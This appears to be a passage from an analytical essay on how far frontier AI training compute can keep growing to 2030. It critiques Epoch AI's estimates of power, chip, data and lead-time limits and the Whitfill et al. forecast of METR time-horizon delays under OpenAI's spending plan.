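The roughly 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web would therefore support a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Images, video and audio raise the supply to the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. Because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, that 50-fold range becomes a roughly 3,000-fold range in compute. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which models generate, but estimated that relying on it would roughly double the compute a model needs.

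Latency sets a limit that extra chips can't remove. Training processes data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time because signals have to pass through the model's layers in order. Bigger batches help only up to a point. A model with 700 trillion parameters would need about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens each. At a tenth of a second per batch, training would take nine months and use 6 × 10^31 FLOP, far above the trend for 2030.

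Moving data between and within chips may become a problem much sooner. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the limit for efficient training at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, assuming current technology and runs of at most three months. Better hardware and longer runs would raise this limit. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is ten times larger, so it would need better networks and chips as well as more of them.

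Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power likely to be the first limit and chip manufacturing the next. It says its simulation correlates run length positively with growth in power capacity, because developers short of power would train for longer. The positive sign looks wrong, since that reasoning implies a negative correlation. If the simulation did use a positive correlation, it combined long runs with plentiful power too often, and the range for power is somewhat too wide.

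A feasible run is one that a developer could carry out if it were willing to pay. Epoch AI estimated that the necessary cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and left open whether anyone would spend that much. Its ranges are for the largest feasible run, so they aren't prediction intervals for the largest run that will actually take place in 2030. Epoch AI's conclusion also supports growth of 4x a year better than 5x, because six years at 5x from the same starting point would lead to 8 × 10^29 FLOP, four times the level it considered likely to be feasible.

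### The case for continued investment

In its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI moved from estimating what was possible to forecasting what was likely. It expects training compute to keep growing 4x to 5x a year until 2030. Synthetic data, which the 2024 analysis excluded, now helps make up for the shortage of human text. For example, reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1 turned tens of millions of tokens of human data into trillions of generated ones. The estimated power demand of the largest run rises from 6 to about 10 gigawatts, but according to the report, developers may not manage runs beyond a few gigawatts by 2030.

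The report supports its case for investment with three kinds of evidence. The revenues of leading AI companies had grown about 3x a year, and at that rate they would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Companies were building or planning the next generation of clusters, which would be enough to stay on trend until 2028. The potential returns were also very large. In one model, doubling output on half of all remote work tasks would raise GDP by 7% to 10%.

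The construction plans are the best of this evidence, but they end in 2028. The revenue argument uses one extrapolation to support another, and both depend on AI models continuing to improve enough to attract customers. Epoch AI recognises that a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation or supply shortages could slow growth, and that AI that can automate research could speed it up, but it gives no probabilities for these. For 2029 and 2030, the forecast rests mostly on a scenario in which investors stay confident.

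The largest training run can't grow faster than the world's total AI computing power forever. In 2025 the largest run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was running, and that capacity was growing 2.3x a year. If run lengths stay flat while training compute grows 4.5x a year, the largest run's share roughly doubles every year. In early 2029 it would reach 26%, the 2024 analysis's central estimate of the share one run could use (the range was 16% to 40%). If the global stock instead keeps tripling every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, the share will not reach 26% until 2031.

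### If runs stop getting longer

A long training run has an opportunity cost, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. Suppose a run has to end on a fixed date, and hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of T years uses the technology of T years earlier, so what it achieves is proportional to

T × e^(−gT).

The longest worthwhile training run lasts 1/g years, where g is the combined logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic progress and price-performance. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and price-performance 1.35x, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and the limit is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's result, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If run lengths grow 1.4x a year, frontier models would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

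Another version of the calculation, on a staging copy of Epoch AI's website, sets the limit at one year. It compares the compute of frontier models, which grows 4.8x a year, with the compute the same hardware could supply in a full year, which grows 3.2x. The first catches up with the second in March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. After that, growth would fall to 3.2x a year unless developers added hardware faster. These figures are provisional because the published page gives neither growth rate.

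Over five years, growth of 4.8x a year multiplies compute by about 2,500, and growth of 3.2x a year multiplies it by about 340. The slower rate is estimated from only 19 models, and its 90% interval of 2.3x to 4.3x a year compounds to a factor of 64 to 1,500. The 2.4x a year from the breakdown of growth would give a factor of 80.

The interval for the 2029 crossing understates the uncertainty in the date because it measures only fit error within one scenario, in which training runs lengthen until they last a year and then abruptly stop lengthening. Changing the limit to about nine months moves the central date to May 2027, before the interval begins. Allowing runs of three years moves it to 2031. Even with a one-year limit, extending the trend in run lengths directly gives an interval from 2026 to 2036, more than three times as wide.

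The effect on the largest training run of 2030 depends on when the slowdown starts. The table projects training compute from Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP, July 2025) to the start of 2030.

| Growth after July 2025 | Largest run at the start of 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 4.8x throughout | 6 × 10^29 |
| 4.8x, then 3.2x from March 2029 | 4 × 10^29 |
| 4.8x, then 3.2x from May 2027 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 3.2x throughout | 9 × 10^28 |
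| 2.4x throughout | 3 × 10^28 |

The 90% interval for the 4.8x rate alone, 4.1x to 5.6x, gives a 2030 range of 3 × 10^29 to 1.2 × 10^30. A ceiling reached in 2029 therefore changes the 2030 forecast by less than the error in the fitted slope, but one already in effect changes it by considerably more. The latter is a real possibility, since *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier training runs have settled at around two months.

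The power a training run needs also depends on how long it lasts. According to the 2024 analysis, a 5-gigawatt campus would need more than 300 days to complete a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Developers who limit runs to nine months or less would need more power, or several sites.

### If bigger projects take longer

In 2025 Epoch AI also argued that growth would slow because large projects take longer to pay off. Investors who are unsure of the returns would prefer to expand tenfold and see the results before deciding again, rather than expand a thousandfold at once. The wait between decisions grows with the size of the project.

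| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

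Lead times grow by about one year for every tenfold increase in scale. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion of compute in 2025, and its stock of compute was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this until around 2035, cutting average growth to about 1.5x a year.

The direction of the argument is convincing, but the five-year delay is hard to reproduce. $15 billion to $1 trillion is an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude, so with one extra year per order of magnitude, the cluster would arrive in 2032. Even if the second tenfold increase added two years of delay, it would arrive in 2033. Five years is close to the entire lead time of a trillion-dollar project, so Epoch AI may have counted delays that OpenAI had already experienced by 2025. Epoch AI gives no interval for the date,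 and it once uses eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year.

Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while projects of that size typically take one to two years. The argument also concerns a company's total compute, not its largest training run. Epoch AI expected that training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years if companies gave them a larger share of the total.

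### Spending and supply by late 2026

Spending by AI developers had not slowed by late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grew 3x a year, faster than the 2.2x in the lead-time argument, although the 2.2x measures growth in the value of an accumulated stock rather than in annual spending.

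Financing this growth has become harder. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding. Their spending then depends more on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds in much less time than it takes to build a data centre.

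The supply of chips is growing quickly, but more slowly than training compute has. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the bottlenecks in 2025, which are the chip constraints the 2024 analysis had identified.

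Electricity has not stopped the build-out so far. By July 2026 AI used tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. The 2024 analysis projected that AI capacity in the United States would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 in 2030, which implies about 8 by mid-2026. If at least half of the world's AI power use is in the United States, growth has been faster than projected. Local shortages are still possible, because a single training run needs its power in one place or at a few well-connected sites.

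Demand from users may be a more immediate limit on training. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. *AI in 2030* argued that inference (running finished models for users) would not take compute away from training, but that argument is weaker when a company is turning away paying customers.

None of these analyses modelled a pause in training for safety reasons, though developers made such pauses in 2026. A short pause has little effect on a forecast for 2030. If the largest run grows 4.8x a year, delaying every later run by a month would make the largest run at any later date about 12% smaller, and a six-month delay would cut it by more than half. The reduction is smaller if construction continues during the pause, because the next run can then start on a larger cluster.

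### GPT-5 and the measured trend

Training compute can also fall behind its trend even when none of these limits holds it back. Each earlier GPT model used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a GPT-5 on that path would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI says GPT-5 instead probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI chose to post-train a smaller model.

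OpenAI may have been disappointed with GPT-4.5, its larger model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Post-training now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a test or another model scores them, and training reinforces the attempts that succeeded. When this improves a model with less compute than extra pretraining would need, a developer has good reason to use its compute there.

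The largest run can therefore shrink while a company's total compute grows. If total compute grows 4x in a year, about OpenAI's rate in 2024 and 2025, and the largest run's share falls from 10% to 2%, that run will be 20% smaller than the previous year's. A share this small is plausible, since most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

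In an investment bust, developers have less compute for everything. After a shift to reinforcement learning and inference, fewer models may cross a threshold based on training compute, even as AI becomes more capable and more widely used. A regulator who saw only the number of models above the threshold couldn't tell which had happened. Data on total compute would help, as would a clear rule on whether the text a model generates during reinforcement learning counts towards its training compute.

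There are reasons to think training runs will grow again. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that a developer can cut inference compute by about ten times, at the same performance, by using ten times more training compute. A company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could get the same results with 10 units of each, or 20 in total instead of 101. A larger training run saves more compute when more people use the model. Epoch AI also thought that GPT-6 would probably not repeat the drop in training compute, but there is no public estimate of its compute to test this.

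### How far ahead the evidence reaches

Long construction times make the next year or two easier to forecast, because outsiders can see most large data centres well before they open. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024. That rate comes from ten observations, and when Epoch AI varied them to reflect errors in capacity and dates, it got rates from 2.3x to 5.1x. It expected xAI's Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, and no other site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. Epoch AI describes this as a return to trend, although the fitted line would be at about 5 million by then.

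These sites are large enough for training compute to keep growing 4x to 5x a year until early 2028, but only if a developer gives most of its largest site to one training run. In 100 days, with chips running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, Colossus 2 could complete a run of about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. That is about twice what growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would give for October 2026. Hyperion could reach 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP at the start of 2028, when the same trend would be at 2.8 × 10^28.

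After early 2028 the evidence is much weaker. Developers can still add data centres for 2029 and 2030 if they commit to them soon. New chip factories take four to five years, so any not started by late 2026 will probably contribute little before 2031. Even if investment boomed, most of the extra chips would have to come from existing factories, upgrades, and factories already under construction. A fall in investment could take effect much sooner, because companies can cancel orders within months. Scenarios for 2030 should therefore leave more room below the trend than above it, as the 2022 projection did through its weighted reversion dates.

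## An AI capability forecast under OpenAI's own compute plan

A slowdown in compute after 2028 would also affect forecasts of what AI models will be able to do. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast the length of task that AI can complete under two paths for OpenAI's compute, one based on the historical trend and the other on OpenAI's own spending plan. One milestone came seven years later under the spending plan than under the historical trend. They give no uncertainty interval for any of the delays.

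### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success to human completion time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes.

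A model with a two-hour horizon can solve some two-hour tasks every time and fail others every time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3x growth a year. The 80% horizon followed a similar trend but was roughly five times shorter. METR uses an exponential curve because it fits much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It rejects a logistic trend, which would eventually level off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and small changes in the data would greatly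 change the estimated ceiling. The fit therefore gives almost no information about when growth might slow.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues start from two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and on a multiplier A for the quality of the algorithms:

Y = F(AC).

If A doubles, the same training compute achieves what twice as much would have achieved before. The second equation, a standard one in the economics of growth, describes how algorithms improve:

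dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here E is the compute a company uses for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, then the growth rate of the horizon equals

γ × (1 + λ/β) × the growth rate of research compute,

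where γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work, which gives a multiplier of 0.89.

The forecast itself does not need these separate values, because the past ratio of the two growth rates already contains them:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth.

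All four rates are logarithmic. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the ratio from OpenAI alone, because the most data on both quantities is available for it. They reconstructed its research compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, and converted dollars to FLOP with some guesswork about which chips it used and what it paid for them. Compute and horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the ratio is about 1. If compute growth halves from 0.52 orders of magnitude a year (3.3x) to 0.26 (1.8x), the horizon also grows by 0.26 orders of magnitude a year, and doubles every 14 months instead of every 7.

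The second equation has no term for human or AI researchers. It therefore excludes a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems improve the algorithms used to build better AI systems, and progress accelerates without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such a loop begins, if one does.

The two historical trends cannot show that compute caused horizons to grow, because any two quantities that grow exponentially have a constant ratio of growth rates, and OpenAI's staff also grew over these years. More direct evidence comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share nearly the same algorithms. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variance in the logarithm of the horizon, and for 95% after a correction for how efficiently each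 model used its compute. This supports the assumption that γ is constant, but it does not test the link between experiments and algorithms, which accounts for nearly half of the multiplier.

### The delays under OpenAI's plan

In the first compute path, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate. The second follows the company's own spending forecast to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025, and then continues at the 2029–2030 growth rate. Both assume that computation per dollar improves as it did from 2018 to 2025. The paths grow at similar rates until about 2028, when the second slows. One reason the paper gives for considering a slowdown is the longer lead times described in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

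| Milestone | Delay under OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Later milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. The table allows a rough estimate of the slower rate. A working month is about 4.2 times as long as a working week, so going from one to the other takes 2.1 doublings, or 14 months on the old trend. The delay grows by two years between the two milestones, so under the plan the same doublings take about 38 months, or 19 months each. Each doubling therefore adds about a year to the delay. An 80% horizon that is five times shorter needs another 2.3 doublings, which would bring the delay from 4 years to a little over 6. This is reasonably close to the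 reported 7, given that the published delays are rounded.

A doubling every 19 months is growth of about 1.6x a year, and with a ratio of 1, research compute would grow at the same rate. If price-performance improves 1.3x a year, OpenAI's research spending would grow only about 20% a year by the end of the decade. The long delays depend on that last growth rate, which Whitfill and colleagues take from a single pair of years in OpenAI's plan and extend indefinitely.

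### The delay and the errors of the fit

The paper gives a confidence interval only for past algorithmic progress, which it estimates at 3.5x a year (95% interval 1.9x to 37x). Other studies of METR's data give a sense of how much error in the fit could move the milestones.

In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the error bars on a model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The period used to fit the trend matters more. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projects that models will reach one-month tasks at the end of 2027 if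 the faster recent growth continues, and at the end of 2029 if growth follows the long-run trend.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the date of one-month tasks at 50% |
|---|---|
| Doubling time wrong by 10% | About 4 months |
| Current horizon wrong by a factor of two | 7 months on the trend, 19 months at the slower rate |
| Recent or long-run trend | 2 years |
| Past compute trend or OpenAI's plan | About 4 years |

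The first two rows are calculated from the trend, starting from GPT-5's horizon. On these figures the compute scenario matters most, but the last two rows interact. If one-month tasks arrive at the end of 2027, before compute slows, the delay almost disappears. Even the seven-year delay at 80% would mostly disappear, since the stricter threshold adds only a few months on the recent trend. The headline result therefore depends on both the long-run horizon trend and OpenAI's plan.

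The shape of F can matter even more than the compute scenario. The Llama and Qwen data level off slightly at the top, so Whitfill and colleagues also tried a curve in which γ falls as compute grows. It accounted for 97% of the variance instead of 95%, a small gain for an extra parameter. But it raised the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven, a model-form error of five years.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to doubt the straight line. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth behind the long-run ratio was therefore unusually easy to achieve, and projecting it forward could make even the slower forecast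 too fast.

### What happened to the plan in 2026

OpenAI's reported spending plans rose during 2026, but the reports do not all use the same definition.

| Source of the figure | Amount through 2030 | Stated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Report of February 2026 | About $600 billion | Total compute spending |
| Report of July 2026 | About $750 billion | Computing power to develop and run models |
| Company presentation of July 2026 | $856 billion | Computing resources and infrastructure, 2026–2030 |

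The first figure comes from The Business Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around US$600 billion through 2030*. The second comes from Mint's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*, which attributes the increase to new agreements with cloud providers. The third comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, based on a presentation that the Financial Times had seen. Stan (2026) compares the first and third in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

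The $750 billion and $856 billion figures may be different measures of one plan rather than successive revisions. The higher figure became public in September, but The Business Times' *OpenAI sees burning through US$278 billion by 2030* traces it to July and describes it as also including infrastructure. The rise from $600 billion is more clearly a revision, because Mint's source gives both the old and the new projection.

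None of the three figures measures the same thing as the slowdown paper, which excludes the cost of running models for users. OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2030 also rose, from more than $280 billion to $350 billion, so much of the extra compute may be for customers. If research gets any of it, the delays shrink. If research compute were 43% higher in every year from 2026, matching the rise from $600 billion to $856 billion, later milestones would arrive about ten months sooner, because 43% is about half a doubling at the slower rate.

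OpenAI may have revised its plan by a larger amount since the paper. The title of The Information's article gives a figure of $350 billion, and if that covers the same costs, the plan has grown by a factor of 2.4. If that growth applied evenly to research, later milestones would arrive about two years earlier.

The yearly path matters more than the total. If the extra money arrives mainly in 2030 and raises the final growth rate of compute from 1.6x to 1.8x, the horizon then doubles every 14 months instead of every 19. If it arrives early, the final rate could fall. The published totals do not show when the money arrives. Anyone with the yearly figures could enter them in Whitfill and colleagues' web tool, which converts any compute path into a horizon path.

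The plan is also a goal that depends on investors' money. In the July presentation, OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it takes in by the end of 2030, and Tom's Hardware reports that the $122 billion it raised in March could run out in 2028. If OpenAI failed to raise more that year, its compute would fall below even the paper's slower path.

### Measurements since the forecast

METR's 2026 results are ahead of the seven-month trend. On 8 May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which suggests that the model was near or above that limit. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, that trend would reach 16 hours around March 2027, so Mythos Preview was nearly a year early. The comparison is loose because METR moved to a larger set of tasks in between. But even if GPT-5's horizon had been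 3.5 hours on the new tasks, the trend would not have reached 16 hours until November 2026.

These results are not evidence for or against the predicted delay, because the two compute paths hardly differ before 2028. They count against a constant ratio between horizon growth and compute growth, unless the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's research compute also sped up. They also show a weakness in using one company's data. If another developer has the most capable model, a slowdown at OpenAI might not delay the frontier by the same amount.

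METR needs longer tasks to measure the milestones themselves. One month of work is about 167 hours, ten times the length at which METR's measurements became unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

AI may progress more slowly on ordinary work than on the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks its models complete at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. A model that reaches the one-month milestone on such tasks might still fail at much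 of what an employee does in a month.

### Whether algorithms would slow with compute

The main objection to the forecast is that algorithmic progress may not slow in step with compute growth. Progress also depends on researchers' ideas, and a company that adds less hardware could still hire more researchers or use AI to make them more productive.

Whitfill and colleagues reply that investment pays for both staff and compute, so growth in both would probably slow together, and the original rule would then still hold. They also tried adding human researchers to the second equation, with a weight of 0.67 on labour and 0.33 on experimental compute. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6x a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. (Their formula gives 42% if compute had been growing 3.3x a year before the slowdown.) The effect is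 small because compute still contributes through both training and experiments.

This is a good answer about human staff, but AI could make research labour grow much faster than hiring does. With the same values, research labour would have to grow about 5.5x a year to fully offset a halving of compute growth. No company could hire that fast for long, though AI assistance might supply part of the growth.

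METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic offers some evidence that using AI is already speeding up the company's progress. Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that share very uncertain.

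Under the paper's rule, progress should nearly double only if research compute grows much faster. Still, the study measured benchmark scores at one company, and METR noted that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Anthropic's researchers were not short of new hardware that year, so the study does not show whether AI assistance could keep algorithms improving at the same pace once experimental compute stops growing quickly. The equation's result in that case depends heavily on the assumption that labour can substitute for experiments.
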